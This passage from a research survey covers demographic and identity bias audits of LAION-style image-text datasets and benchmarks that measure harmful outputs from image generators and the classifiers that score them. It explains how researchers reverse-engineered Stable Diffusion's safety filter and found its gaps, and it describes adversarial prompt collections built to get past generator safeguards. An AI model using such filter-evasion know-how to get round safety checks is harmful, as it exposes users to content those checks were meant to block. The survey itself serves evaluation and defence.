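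Race is much harder to classify. The classifier matched 87% of the labels in its own test set, but people disagree about such labels. Girrbach and colleagues measured agreement with kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. Human annotators reached 0.654 with one another and 0.638 with the classifier. The classifier therefore agrees with annotators about as well as they agree with one another, but their disagreement leaves less confidence in the racial categories themselves.

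Errors also affect some groups more than others. The three AI models checked a million candidates per category and confirmed 33.5% for "Black" but only 2.7% for "Latino". The classifier therefore learned "Latino" from the few people who looked most typical to all three models, which partly explains why it found so few Latinos. The classifier also labelled White people "unclear" more often than others, so the true share of White people is probably higher than 28%.

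The figures for Middle Eastern people are especially uncertain. In a test set with equal numbers from each category, the classifier mislabeled about 1% of people from the other categories as Middle Eastern. Middle Eastern people are rare in the full dataset, so errors at that rate could account for a large share of the people given that label. Random errors would weaken the measured link with crime words, and the true figure would be even higher than +206%. But if the classifier took uniforms or desert backgrounds as signs of a Middle Eastern person, the errors would inflate the figure.

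A more basic objection is that nobody should assign such labels at all, because a photograph shows clothes, hair and skin, not how people identify. Gender labels limited to male and female misgender some people and leave out non-binary people. The racial categories mix skin colour with geography and ethnicity, and later researchers may treat them as facts. Lists of people sorted by race could also help someone build a surveillance system.

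Girrbach and colleagues raise most of these objections themselves. They reply that models demonstrably have racial and gender stereotypes, and that nobody can trace these to the data without labelling the data by the same visual cues. They draw conclusions only about groups and describe the labels as perceived gender and race. They say that current models rarely recognize non-binary people, and that even human annotators labelled fewer than 1% of people in one comparison dataset as non-binary. They release the gender and race labels only to researchers who request them and accept conditions of use.

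The reply is convincing for large differences between groups, which no one could have measured otherwise. But restricting the labels is a weaker safeguard than it sounds, because the written descriptions of each person are public and anyone could recover many of the labels from them with a text search. Published examples include "a woman with dark, curly hair" and a person in "traditional Middle Eastern attire". The reply also does not hold for groups that cannot be recognized by sight.

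### Queer people in captions

Photographs seldom show sexual orientation, so an audit of it has to rely on words. In *SoUnD Framework*, Díaz, Dev and colleagues (2023) proposed a general scheme for auditing who is in a dataset, what else is in it, and how the two are associated. As an example, they examined terms for queer identities in LAION-400M, using one classifier to assign topics to the captions and another to detect sexual content in the images.

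Most of the words that frequently accompanied each term were other terms for queer identities. Many of the leading topics were sexual, even for "heterosexuality", whose most frequent topic was "LGBT Porn". People rarely write in a caption that someone is straight or gay unless the picture is about sexuality. The dataset may well include a gay couple at a supermarket, but a search for identity terms won't find them if the caption just describes two men shopping.

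Díaz and colleagues report that a filter for sexual content could remove nearly half the uses of some identity terms. Unless developers add other material, they would have to choose between a dataset that presents queer people largely through pornography and one that hardly mentions them. The researchers call their analysis a toy example and give no error rates for their classifiers, so "nearly half" is a rough figure. If the image classifier is more likely to flag pictures of queer people than comparable pictures of others, the true overlap between these terms and sexual content is smaller.

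### What CLIP filtering removes

The mix of people in LAION's datasets reflects both the web and CLIP filtering. An auditor needs the data from before CLIP filtering to separate the two effects, and DataComp CommonPool preserves it. *Who's in and who's out?* applied a CLIP filter to a version of CommonPool with 12.8 million image-text pairs, kept the best-matching 30%, and compared how often different kinds of pairs passed.

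| Kind of pair | Share that passed |
|---|---|
| All pairs | 30% |
| English text | 48% |
| Text with "woman" or "women" | 61% |
| Image of one face, grouped as female | 25% |
| Image of one face, grouped as male | 28% |
| Image of one face, grouped as Black female | 29% |
| Image of one face, grouped as Black male | 35% |

Language affected pass rates the most. English made up 35.5% of a random sample of texts before filtering and, judging by the pass rates, about 57% afterwards. This is to be expected, since OpenAI had trained CLIP on English captions. Among other languages, Spanish, Dutch and French had higher pass rates than non-Western ones. Websites with country domains from outside the West mostly had the lowest pass rates, and American and British news sites had higher rates than those of other countries. The gap between Western and non-Western countries was smaller in English text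 alone, and in some comparisons it disappeared. The English-only LAION-2B-en may therefore be less affected.

Captions with words such as "gay", "lesbian", "bisexual" or "transgender" passed CLIP filtering much less often than those with other identity terms. CLIP must have scored these captions as poorer matches for their images. The sexual material that Díaz and colleagues found may explain this, because pornographic captions are often strings of search terms that don't describe a particular picture. Some such captions had passed CommonPool's NSFW filter.

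The filter also widened the gap between the numbers of men and women. Among about 11,000 images with a single face, Amazon's face analysis software counted 42% more men than women before filtering and 64% more afterwards. When the researchers instead compared CLIP's vectors for the faces with its vectors for portraits of people who had stated their own gender and race, they counted 26% more men before filtering and 39% more afterwards. The two estimates of the gap differ by nearly as much as the filter changed it, but the gap grew under both methods. Girls passed the filter more often than boys, while from the age of 20 men passed more often than women.

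*Who's in and who's out?* calls this pattern "exclusion amplification", in which the filter removes a larger share of the data about groups that are already scarce in the raw data. The results for gender and language fit the pattern, but those for race fit only partly. White people made up two thirds of the faces. Asian faces passed the filter less often than White ones, as expected, but Latino and Black faces passed more often, which made the sample slightly more balanced for those two groups.

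None of this proves that CLIP rejects a picture because of who is in it. Some groups may appear more often on websites with careful alt-text, and even an unbiased filter would then pass more of their pictures. Stock photo sites had the highest pass rate of any type of website, 20 percentage points above the next. Their captions are written to help customers find pictures, so they match the pictures well. The filter therefore passes a larger share of staged photographs of models, which could affect the roles people appear in as well as their numbers.

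### Compared with what?

These studies use different baselines. *Who's in and who's out?* compares filtered data with the raw web data, which isolates the filter's effect but treats the web's own skew as neutral. For crime words, Girrbach and colleagues use each group's share of the same dataset as the baseline. Judging a group's overall share requires a standard from outside the data. Smith and colleagues find two such standards in research on generated images: equal shares for all groups, and shares that match the real population. Both could apply to training data.

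Whether a group counts as overrepresented can depend on the baseline. With seven racial categories, an equal share would be 14%, so White people, who make up at least 56% of those with a label, have about four times that share. The excess is similar relative to the world population, of which roughly 15% lives in Europe, North America and Australia. But the White share of the dataset is close to that of the United States, where about 58% of residents are White and not Hispanic. South Asians are fewer than Black people in LAION-400M and so have less than 14% of the labels. That might be close to an equal share, but it is far below their share of the world's population, which is a quarter, and could be well above their share in the United States.

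Girrbach and colleagues found about 602,000 images of people captioned with "India" or "Indian", more than for any country except the United States. France had 469,000. India is well represented in absolute numbers, but France has about 16 times as many images relative to its population.

The right reference depends on what the data is for. Equal shares make sense if a generator should draw every group equally well, since it needs enough examples of each. World population suits a product for users everywhere, and a national reference suits one for a single country. Díaz and colleagues argue that good representation varies with time and place, and decline to give a fixed list of groups to count. For instance, a list of disability terms from 30 years ago would differ from one made today.

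Real-world statistics are a more doubtful guide for judging associations. Men make up most of the people arrested in practically every country, so a dataset in which they dominate the crime captions may be fairly accurate. Applying the same argument to race would mean counting differences in policing and news coverage as accuracy. For queer people, the main problem is how they are depicted. The number of mentions could match their share of the population exactly even if half of the pictures were pornographic.

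A reference also needs a tolerance, because no dataset will match it exactly. Smith and colleagues criticize much of the research on generated images for measuring distance from an ideal without saying how much distance is acceptable. With a tolerance of five percentage points, LAION-400M would barely count as gender-balanced, since about 55% of the people with a clear label are men. It would not count as racially balanced, because its White share is more than 40 points above an equal share among seven racial groups.

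## Tests with prompts written by users

Audits of training data don't measure how often a generator produces offensive images. To measure this, researchers give the generator a fixed set of prompts, make several images from each, and count the images that people or classifiers judge inappropriate. The resulting percentage depends as much on the prompts as on the generator, because any generator that follows instructions will produce more inappropriate images when asked for pornography than when asked for landscapes.

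### Collecting the I2P prompts

In September and October 2022, soon after the release of Stable Diffusion, Schramowski and colleagues collected the prompts for I2P (Inappropriate Image Prompts), a benchmark that later researchers have often reused. They had first tried sentences from a benchmark of toxic text for language models. Those sentences don't describe anything visible, and Stable Diffusion often turned them into pictures of random letters. (The classifiers flagged 40% of the images anyway, which is a reason not to trust small differences in their scores.)

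The researchers then used Lexica, a searchable gallery of images that people had made with Stable Diffusion on its official Discord server. Lexica stores the prompt with each image.

1. For each of their seven categories, the researchers wrote search phrases, 26 in total. Hate had only the phrase "hate", while illegal activity had "vandalism", "theft", "drug use" and "illegal activity".
2. They entered each phrase in Lexica, which, like the LAION-400M search page, uses CLIP to find the closest images.
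3. They saved the prompts behind the top 250 images for each phrase, which gives at most 6,500 prompts.
4. They removed duplicates, because different phrases often led to the same image. This left 4,703 prompts.

The prompts average 20 tokens (words or pieces of words). Many name artists or styles, as users of early generators often did to control the look of a picture.

### Results for Stable Diffusion 1.4

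Schramowski and colleagues used Stable Diffusion 1.4 without any safety measures to generate ten images from each prompt, about 47,000 in total. They counted an image as inappropriate if either of two classifiers flagged it: Q16, which detects inappropriate content in general, or NudeNet, which detects nudity.

By this count, 39% of the images were inappropriate. The rate was highest for shocking content (52%), followed by violence (43%), hate and self-harm (40% each), sexual content (35%), and harassment and illegal activity (34% each). The researchers estimate that the classifiers wrongly flag about 9% of images, so the true overall rate may be closer to a third.

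They also report the "expected maximum inappropriateness", which describes the worst result a user should expect from a number of prompts. To calculate it, they draw 25 prompts at random, look up the share of inappropriate images for each, and keep only the highest share. They repeat the draw many times and take the average. If $r_i$ is the share for the $i$-th prompt in a draw, the measure is

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{1\le i\le 25} r_i\Big].$$

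Someone who tries 25 I2P prompts with Stable Diffusion 1.4 should expect 96% of the images from the worst prompt to be inappropriate.

This number sounds worse than it is, because a maximum can be very high even when most prompts are fine. Suppose one prompt in ten always gives inappropriate images and the other nine never do. Only 10% of all images would be inappropriate, but a draw of 25 prompts would include at least one bad prompt 93% of the time, so the expected maximum would be 93%. False alarms also push the measure up as the number of prompts grows, which is why Schramowski and colleagues question its value for large numbers of prompts.

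### Harm from harmless wording

The researchers also scored the prompts for toxicity with Perspective API. Only 1.5% of them, about 70, counted as toxic. Even if every image from those 70 had been inappropriate, they would account for only 1.5 of the 39 percentage points. Nearly all the inappropriate images therefore came from prompts that a toxicity filter would have let through, and the researchers conclude that blocking "bad" words is not a reliable safeguard.

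That conclusion is sound, but the other 98.5% of the prompts weren't necessarily innocent. Perspective API checks for abusive language of the kind people use in online arguments. A polite request for a nude or a massacre isn't abusive, so it can get a low score. Schramowski and colleagues say that some I2P prompts clearly imply inappropriate content while others don't mention it. The toxicity score can't separate these two groups. A better test would have people read each prompt without seeing the images and write down what they expect to see.

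Some harmless wording leads to inappropriate images. A generator learns which pictures tend to accompany a word, including associations that the user doesn't have in mind. For example, Schramowski and colleagues combined country names with the word "body" and often got nudity. An artist's name can have a similar effect. Someone who asks for a portrait in the style of a painter of nightmares may get a mutilated face, although no word in the prompt describes one.

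*ToViLaG* (2023), a study of toxicity in models that combine images and text, tested several generators other than Stable Diffusion on toxic prompts and on non-toxic but provocative ones. Both kinds of prompt led to toxic images. CogView2 produced the least toxic images from toxic prompts, but showed the largest increase in toxicity from prompt to image when the prompts were non-toxic. Results on toxic prompts therefore don't reliably predict how a generator will handle non-toxic ones.

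### Why 39% is not the rate in ordinary use

I2P's prompts come from real users, but Lexica, which searches by image, returned them because they had already produced pictures resembling, say, "suffering" or "bodily fluids". The 39% therefore doesn't measure the risk that a typical user faces. If only one Lexica prompt in a hundred tended to give offensive pictures, a search for offensive pictures would still return mostly those prompts, and the benchmark result would be about the same.

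The selection also affects comparisons between generators. All the pictures on Lexica at the time came from Stable Diffusion, so I2P contains prompts that bring out the weaknesses of that model. Another generator may have different weaknesses and score better without being safer. According to the benchmark's documentation, newer generators could also raise problems that I2P doesn't cover.

I2P is more useful for comparing a model with a modified version of itself, since the prompts are equally hard for both. Researchers mostly use it this way when they test safer generation methods.

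### Other collections of prompts

Qu, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Unsafe Diffusion*, tested four generators with four sets of prompts and sorted unsafe images into five categories: sexually explicit, violent, disturbing, hateful and political. The prompts include 404 from Lexica, 500 posts from the forum 4chan that weren't written to generate images, and 30 that follow a fixed template.

For *T2ISafety*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2025) started with large public collections of prompts that people had written for Midjourney, Stable Diffusion and other generators. They removed duplicates, had language models sort the rest by topic, and kept about 70,000 prompts in 44 categories covering toxicity, privacy and fairness. They used 2,669 prompts for the test, of which 1,787 concern toxic content such as sexual images, hate, humiliation and violence. Because they sorted prompts by wording rather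 than by the resulting images, the test is less tied to the weaknesses of one generator than I2P is. But it contains more open requests for harmful content, so it is less useful for studying harmful images that users didn't ask for.

Li and colleagues tested 15 generators and found no steady improvement from older to newer ones. On the toxicity prompts, Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced unsafe images 43% of the time and the medium-sized version of Stable Diffusion 3 did so 40% of the time. SDXL, released between the two, had the lowest rate at 17%, but its faster variant SDXL-Turbo reached 49%. Speeding up a model can evidently undo much of its safety, or at least change which prompts lead to unsafe images.

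Parrish, Bartolo and colleagues (2023) announced Adversarial Nibbler as an open public competition, with rewards for participants who found prompts that led generators to produce unsafe images. They were most interested in what *Adversarial Nibbler* (2024), the report on the results, calls "implicitly adversarial" prompts, which look safe but trigger unsafe images for reasons that aren't obvious. A crowd can find kinds of failure that a small research team wouldn't think of. But because participants were looking for failures, the collection can't show how often a generator fails. Not all the entries were new, since Brack, Schramowski and Kersting (2023) describe in *Distilling Adversarial Prompts from Safety Benchmarks* how they contributed over 1,000 prompts from existing benchmarks.

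For *T2I-RiskyPrompt*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gathered 12,251 prompts from earlier benchmarks and from the language model GPT-4o, which wrote new ones about illegal activity, company logos and cartoon characters. They then had language models rewrite the prompts into clear, fluent descriptions, without preserving users' original wording. Finally, they tried the prompts on Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX and dropped those that didn't produce the intended content. This left 6,432 prompts in six categories: pornography, violence, disturbing content, illegal activities, copyright infringement and political sensitivity.

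User prompts are often strings of tags, and Zhang and colleagues argue that such prompts produce risky images largely because they are vague and the generators are random. Rewriting the prompts to be clear makes the results more repeatable, but the test then measures how well a generator can make harmful images on request rather than how often users come across them.

Stable Diffusion 1.4 failed on 79% of these prompts, Stable Diffusion 3 on 92%, and HiDream, a 2025 model, on 90%. Zhang and colleagues made two images per prompt and counted a failure if either was risky, which raises the numbers. A generator that produced risky images 70% of the time would fail on 91% of prompts by this rule. The averages also include logos and cartoon characters, which may expose a company to lawsuits but wouldn't offend many viewers.

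Failure rates varied by category. PixArt, a generator that apparently has built-in protection against pornography, failed on only 21% of the explicit sexual prompts, compared with 98% for Stable Diffusion 1.4. But it failed on 91% of the prompts for bloody scenes, compared with 68% for Stable Diffusion 1.4. Its developers seem to have addressed sexual content but not violence. For theft and robbery, the failure rate rose from 73% with Stable Diffusion 1.4 to 96% with HiDream. To depict a theft, a generator has to show one person taking something from another, and older models are bad at showing such relationships.

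### Offensive text inside images

Early generators could hardly spell, so offensive writing in their pictures wasn't much of a problem. Newer ones can put legible words on signs, T-shirts and posters. In *Beautiful Images, Toxic Words*, Kumar, Dziedzic and colleagues (2025) built ToxicBench to test whether newer generators would produce offensive text. They inserted 437 offensive words, including insults, slurs and sexual terms, into prompts from an existing benchmark for text in images.

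All five generators they tested wrote offensive text in images. The researchers used software to read the text in each picture and a classifier to check it for toxicity. They detected offensive text in 91% of the images from FLUX, 76% from Stable Diffusion 3, 65% from Infinity, 61% from DeepFloyd IF and 50% from SDXL. The true rates are probably higher, because a small spelling mistake can make the software miss a word that a person would still recognize. In the version they published in 2026, Kumar, Blanchard and colleagues again found that every generator they tested was vulnerable.

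The ToxicBench ranking mostly reflects how well each generator can spell. FLUX did worst because it produces the clearest text, and a generator that garbled every word would get a perfect score. The prompts asked for the offensive words, so ToxicBench doesn't show how often generators produce them without being asked.

### The same generators on different prompts

The studies described above used different generators and different rules for judging images, so their percentages aren't directly comparable. Zhang and colleagues reran several prompt collections on the same eight generators, with one image per prompt and the same two classifiers. They included only prompts about pornography, violence, disturbing content and illegal activity. The table gives the percentage of images flagged for five of the generators.

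| Collection | Prompts | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Stable Diffusion 3 | FLUX | HiDream | Janus-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I2P | 3,270 | 34 | 32 | 23 | 22 | 57 |
| Unsafe Diffusion | 434 | 45 | 42 | 35 | 33 | 78 |
| T2ISafety | 424 | 54 | 49 | 45 | 54 | 64 |
| T2I-RiskyPrompt | 3,484 | 69 | 79 | 76 | 77 | 85 |

Whether HiDream counts as safer than Stable Diffusion 1.4 depends on the prompts used to test them. HiDream produces a smaller share of inappropriate images on I2P, the same share on T2ISafety, and a larger share on T2I-RiskyPrompt.

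How the researchers selected the prompts explains part of this. I2P consists of prompts that had produced inappropriate images with an early Stable Diffusion, which makes that model look worse than most newer ones. T2I-RiskyPrompt consists of prompts that produced such images with Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX, which makes those two look worse than Stable Diffusion 1.4. But HiDream and Janus-Pro were not used to select the T2I-RiskyPrompt prompts and also score high on them, probably because they follow clear instructions better than Stable Diffusion 1.4 does.

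Zhang and colleagues conclude that more capable generators tend to be riskier. This holds for their own prompts, which spell out the harmful content, but not for I2P, on which HiDream, the most capable of the eight by their ranking, has the lowest rate. A better generator may be more likely to produce harmful content when a user asks for it and less likely to produce it by accident. That would fit both results, but nobody has tested it directly, and I2P's bias towards the flaws of Stable Diffusion could produce the same pattern.

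### Multimodal generators

Janus-Pro, a multimodal model that both interprets and produces text and images, has the highest rate in every row of the table. In *When Understanding Becomes a Risk*, Leng, Chu and colleagues (2026) tested whether such models are riskier in general by comparing five of them with two versions of Stable Diffusion 3.5. They used 1,184 prompts from Unsafe Diffusion, I2P and a set of their own, and turned off all external safeguards.

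The multimodal models generally produced unsafe images more often. On a set of 30 long, detailed prompts, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large produced unsafe images 28% of the time and its Turbo version 20%, while the multimodal models ranged from 30% to 61%. When the researchers translated these prompts into Chinese, the rate for both Stable Diffusion models fell to zero because they couldn't interpret the prompts. Several multimodal models still produced unsafe images.

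Leng and colleagues suspected that the English results had a similar cause. They took 50 of the 4chan posts, made a harmless version of each by replacing the offensive words, and counted how often the generators produced damaged images, such as black patches or illegible scraps of text. For the original posts, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large produced damaged images 80% of the time and the Turbo version 66%, compared with less than 5% for each multimodal model. The rates were nearly the same for the harmless versions, so the offensive words weren't the cause. Almost all the damaged images counted as safe.

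Much of the apparent safety of Stable Diffusion 3.5 on these posts therefore comes from its failure to produce a picture. Most prompt tests report only the share of unsafe images, so a generator that produced nothing but grey squares would get a perfect score. Researchers could avoid this problem by reporting damaged images separately or leaving them out of the total.

It's less clear that multimodal models as a class are riskier. On the long prompts, the best of them, TokenFlow, was only two points worse than Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large. Li and colleagues also tested three multimodal models. VILA-U was the worst of their 15 generators, with 64% unsafe images, but LlamaGen (37%) and Show-o (45%) did about as well as the Stable Diffusion models. How developers chose and filtered the training data may matter more than the model's design.

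### News captions turned into harmful prompts

Prompts from users reflect what people typed at one time on one website. In *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models*, Giakoumoglou, Schinas and Papadopoulos (2026) instead started from captions of news photographs and had a freely available language model rewrite them as descriptions of harmful scenes in five categories. They switched off all external filters and entered both the original and the rewritten captions into five open generators: SDXL, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, FLUX.1-dev, and two versions of older models that members of the public had trained further and advertised as able to produce sexual content.

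Eight human annotators, rather than classifiers, rated 1,500 images, 250 for each of the five harmful categories and 250 for the original captions. At least four annotators rated the harm in each image as absent, mild, moderate or extreme. The main results count even mild harm as unsafe, but the full ratings also show the results with a higher threshold.

| Type of prompt | Images with the intended harm, including mild | Moderate or extreme only |
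|---|---|---|
| Gore | 89.2% | 85.2% |
| Sexual content | 47.6% | 38.4% |
| Hate speech | 46.0% | 27.6% |
| Harmful stereotypes | 43.6% | 32.0% |
| Self-harm | 34.5% | 22.9% |

Gore is by far the easiest to produce, and hardly any of it is mild. The hate speech figure falls by two fifths under the stricter rule, so it depends heavily on which rule is used. Annotators agreed less about hate speech and stereotypes than about violence or sex. All eight had a Greek cultural background, and people elsewhere might judge some symbols and caricatures differently. The self-harm figure understates how disturbing those images were, since 72% of them showed some kind of violence, even if the annotators didn't see it as self-harm.

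The researchers also compared the generators, but each percentage is based on only 50 images, which gives a margin of error of up to 14 points either way. For sexual prompts, the difference between FLUX.1-dev (66%) and SDXL (32%) is too large to be due to chance, but the difference between FLUX.1-dev and the two modified models (54% and 50%) could be. It's therefore uncertain whether the public's modifications made the models any worse than an ordinary recent generator on these prompts.

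These rates apply when someone deliberately asks for harmful pictures and there is no filter. They don't apply to companies' products, which normally have filters, or to users who want something harmless. For harmless requests, the original captions are more relevant. Annotators found stereotypes in 3.2% of the images from those captions, hate speech in 2.0%, sexual content in 0.8%, violence in 0.4% and self-harm in none, so at most 6.4% of the images fell into any of these categories.

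That is far below the 39% for I2P. The two figures come from different generators and judges, but the large gap fits the explanation that I2P's rate is high because of how its makers selected the prompts. News captions aren't a good substitute for user prompts either, since few people use image generators to illustrate news. To estimate the rate in ordinary use, researchers would need a random sample of user prompts. The public collections behind T2ISafety contain many such prompts, but Li and colleagues kept only those that fitted their risk categories.

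## Tests of the classifiers that block and score images

Most of the percentages in tests of image generators come from classifiers, because checking every image by hand would take too long. Developers use the same kinds of classifier as safety filters. A classifier can miss an offensive image or flag a harmless one. When a filter makes these errors, users see offensive images or lose harmless ones. In a test, misses make a generator look safer than it is, and false alarms make it look less safe.

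A classifier used both to block images and to score the rest will not count the images it missed. If a developer filters a generator's output with NudeNet and then measures the remaining nudity with NudeNet at the same setting, the result is 0%, however many nude images got through. A second classifier helps only if it has different weaknesses, and many of these classifiers share an underlying model with others. Stable Diffusion's filter and Q16, for instance, both depend on CLIP.

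### Stable Diffusion's original filter

The safety checker that comes with Stable Diffusion compares each finished picture with a list of unwanted concepts. Its developers didn't document it, so Rando, Paleka and colleagues worked out how it works from the code of version 1.4 (*Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, 2022).

1. CLIP turns the finished picture into a vector $u$.
2. The filter computes the cosine similarity between $u$ and three "special care" vectors. If the picture is close to any of them, the filter becomes stricter in the next step.
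3. It computes the similarity between $u$ and 17 other fixed vectors, $c_1$ to $c_{17}$, each of which CLIP had made from a word or phrase. Every concept has its own threshold $t_k$.
4. If any of the 17 similarities is above its threshold, the user gets a black image.

The filter therefore blocks a picture if, for at least one $k$,

$$\cos(u,c_k)>t_k-\delta,$$

where $\delta$ is zero for most pictures and a positive number for those near a special care concept. With a threshold of 0.20 and a $\delta$ of 0.01, say, a picture with a similarity of 0.195 would normally pass, but not if it was also close to one of the three.

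The code contains the 20 vectors but not the words behind them. The developers told Rando and colleagues that they had hidden the words to spare users explicit language. The researchers ran a long list of candidate words through CLIP and compared the resulting vectors with those in the code. They recovered 15 of the 17 concepts exactly and found near-perfect matches for the other two. All 17 concern nudity or sex, and the three special care concepts are depictions of children.

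Stable Diffusion's safety filter covers only sexual content, one of I2P's seven categories. Rando and colleagues generated violent and gory images, some showing children, and the filter blocked none of them. The special care concepts don't help, because they only make the filter stricter about sexual content. A company that built an app on Stable Diffusion in 2022 could easily have assumed that a "safety checker" would block gore, and it had no documentation to correct that assumption. People who try to evade the filter can often get sexual content past it too.

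The filter also blocks harmless pictures. When the researchers asked for a photograph of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, it blocked 8 of 15 attempts, none of them explicit. When they replaced Trump with Joe Biden, Penélope Cruz, "a man" or "a woman", it blocked none. The researchers found that CLIP places pictures of Trump close to the concept "NSFW", presumably because of the text that appears next to such pictures on the web. Some abstract art by a Twitter user also came out close to the unwanted concepts. The researchers didn't search for such cases systematically, so these examples don't give a false alarm rate. They do suggest a weakness in the design, because CLIP similarity measures what an image is associated with, and a picture that shows nothing sexual can still have sexual associations.

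### Filters that read the prompt

A toxicity filter would let through nearly all of the I2P prompts. Newer prompt filters look for a particular concept in the vectors that the generator's text encoder produces.

In *CGCE*, Nguyen and Patel (2025) trained a small classifier to detect prompts that include nudity. A language model wrote the training prompts in pairs with similar content, only one of which included nudity. The classifier compares each word of a prompt with a few words that name the concept, gives the most weight to the closest matches, and outputs a probability. Prompts that score above 0.5 count as unsafe. In a test on over 3,000 prompts from benchmarks designed to get nudity past safeguards, it detected 99.2% with CLIP's text encoder and 99.7% with T5, a text encoder found in newer generators. It wrongly flagged 7.2% of harmless captions from COCO, a collection of everyday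 photographs, with CLIP and 11.3% with T5.

These false alarm rates, which Nguyen and Patel call low, would still produce many mistaken flags because harmless prompts are much more common than requests for nudity. If one prompt in a hundred asks for nudity, then among 10,000 prompts the CLIP version would catch 99 of the 100 unsafe ones and flag about 710 of the 9,900 harmless ones. Nearly nine in ten flagged prompts would be harmless. A user who entered ten harmless prompts would have about an even chance of getting at least one flagged, if the mistakes were independent. The false alarm rate could well be higher for real users, who ask for portraits, fashion and art more often than COCO's captions mention them.

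How much a 7% false alarm rate matters depends on what happens after a prompt is flagged. Nguyen and Patel's software adjusts the prompt's vectors to remove the concept and still produces a picture, so a false alarm makes the picture somewhat less accurate but doesn't block it. That rate would be hard to defend if the software refused flagged prompts outright.

### Moderation tools compared with people

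Developers can send finished images to a moderation service, such as OpenAI's or Amazon's, which returns a score for each type of harm. They can also run an open model themselves, such as LlavaGuard or Google's ShieldGemma 2. Both are vision-language models, which take an image and a question and answer in words. Their makers adapted them to judge whether images are safe.

Giakoumoglou and colleagues used their 1,500 annotated images to test OpenAI's and Amazon's services and ShieldGemma. They report precision, the share of flagged images that people also considered harmful, and recall, the share of harmful images that the tool flagged. For example, a tool that flags 8 of 40 harmful images and 2 harmless ones has a precision of 80% and a recall of 20%. All three tools flagged images that scored above 0.5. Each table cell gives precision, then recall, in per cent.

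| Type of harm | OpenAI | Amazon Rekognition | ShieldGemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 98 / 30 | 65 / 71 | 10 / 20 |
| Violence | 93 / 69 | 94 / 63 | 59 / 37 |
| Self-harm | 93 / 15 | 18 / 65 | 9 / 59 |
| Hate speech | 4 / 4 | 100 / 7 | 22 / 56 |
| Stereotypes | 5 / 8 | 0 / 0 | 10 / 32 |

OpenAI's tool is nearly always right when it flags an image as sexual, but it misses 70% of sexual images. This could be partly because the annotators counted mild images, which a company may have decided to allow. Mild images can't explain all the misses, because they made up only about 31% of the sexual images. Even if the tool missed every mild image, it would have caught only about 44% of the others.

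A tool with low recall may still be able to recognize the content. The researchers also report the area under the ROC curve, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful image gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. A tool that guesses gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. OpenAI's tool gets 0.95 for self-harm, the highest value in the test, even though it flags only 15% of these images. It ranks the images well, but the cut-off score of 0.5 is too high. A developer could catch far more of them by lowering it, but would also get more false alarms.

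Changing the cut-off would not help any of the three tools detect stereotypes, because they all score between 0.46 and 0.49. Neither OpenAI's tool nor ShieldGemma has a category for stereotypes or hate speech, so the researchers used the highest score from any other category. They were in effect testing whether tools built for other purposes also detect stereotypes, and they do not. People also find stereotypes difficult to identify. The annotators' agreement, measured by kappa, was only about 0.6 for hate speech and stereotypes, compared with about 0.85 for violence and sexual content.

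ShieldGemma had a precision of 10% for sexual images. About 12% of the 1,500 images were sexual, so picking images at random would give a precision of about 12%. It would be surprising if a model built for moderation really did no better than chance on such an obvious category. Another group should repeat the test with different instructions to the model before anyone dismisses the model.

The errors also vary between generators, which is worse for research than a high error rate would be. Among all the images generated from sexual prompts, OpenAI's tool flagged 10% of those from FLUX.1-dev, and 46% and 33% of those from the two models that the public had modified. Giakoumoglou and colleagues take these figures as confirmation that the modified models are more prone to sexual content, but their own annotators found no such difference. Perhaps the pictures from FLUX.1-dev are less explicit,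 or look less like the photographs that the tool was trained on. Either way, the tool's count is weak evidence of which generator is worse.

OpenAI's and Amazon's tools also rank the generators differently for gore, even though their precision and recall for violence overall are almost identical. Amazon's tool flagged 77% of the images from Stable Diffusion 3.5, placing that generator first of the five. OpenAI's tool flagged 33%, placing it fourth. The annotators found violence in 98% of the images.

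### How Q16 and NudeNet work

Academic studies have mostly relied on two older and simpler classifiers. One of them, Q16, is named after the question about offensive material in the datasheets questionnaire. Like Stable Diffusion's filter, it starts from an image's CLIP vector. It compares this vector with others that its makers tuned on example images to separate inappropriate pictures from acceptable ones, rather than with a handwritten list of concepts. Q16 can therefore respond to gore, drugs or hate symbols, but its single score doesn't show which of these it responded to, or where in the picture.

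NudeNet is a detector that draws boxes around body parts and gives each box a label, such as "female breast exposed", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. A researcher then has to decide which labels count as nudity and what minimum score to require.

In the I2P results, an image counts as inappropriate if either classifier flagged it, which reduces misses but increases false alarms. If each classifier wrongly flagged 5% of harmless images, and their mistakes were independent, the two together would flag nearly 10% of them.

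Neither classifier checks whether an image still makes sense. Kil, Nam and colleagues (2026), in *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, show images that a safe generation method had reduced to noise, which NudeNet passed because they contained no body to detect. They also compared Q16 with a vision-language model on images from 60 of the I2P prompts about self-harm. With safe latent diffusion at its strongest setting, Q16 flagged only 13% of the images, fewer than for any other method. The vision-language model rated only 5% as both on the subject and free of a clear violation, also the lowest figure for any method. The other 95% either showed self-harm or had lost the subject, and Q16's low count suggests that most had probably lost the subject.

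### What counts as nudity

NudeNet has labels for exposed feet, bellies and armpits, so a researcher who counted every exposed part would class a person in sandals as nude. Researchers choose narrower lists, but their lists differ, so a picture of a topless woman in jeans could count as nude in one study and not in another.

- Schramowski and colleagues counted only exposed genitals, so the picture is acceptable.
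- Kim, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency-Preserving Concept Erasure via Unsafe-Safe Pairing and Directional Fisher-Weighted Adaptation*, count four labels (exposed anus, female breasts, female genitals and male genitals) at a confidence of 0.7 or more. The picture is nude.
- Kil and colleagues gave their vision-language model written rules under which someone "topless but wearing bottoms" is partly nude. Their main measure, the safety rate, includes partly nude pictures among the safe ones. (The same rules list fully exposed breasts as full nudity, but tell the model to choose the milder label in doubtful cases.)
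- Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VisualErase*, count recognizable female breasts, genitals, anus or bare buttocks, so the picture is nude unless something covers or blurs her breasts.

Studies also set different minimum confidence scores for NudeNet. Xiang and colleagues report results at 0.45. Kil and colleagues use 0.8, above NudeNet's default, because they found too many false alarms at lower settings. Each of the three recent studies applied both NudeNet and a vision-language model judge to the same images from unmodified Stable Diffusion.

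| Study | Minimum confidence for NudeNet | Nude according to NudeNet | Nude according to the other judge |
|---|---|---|---|
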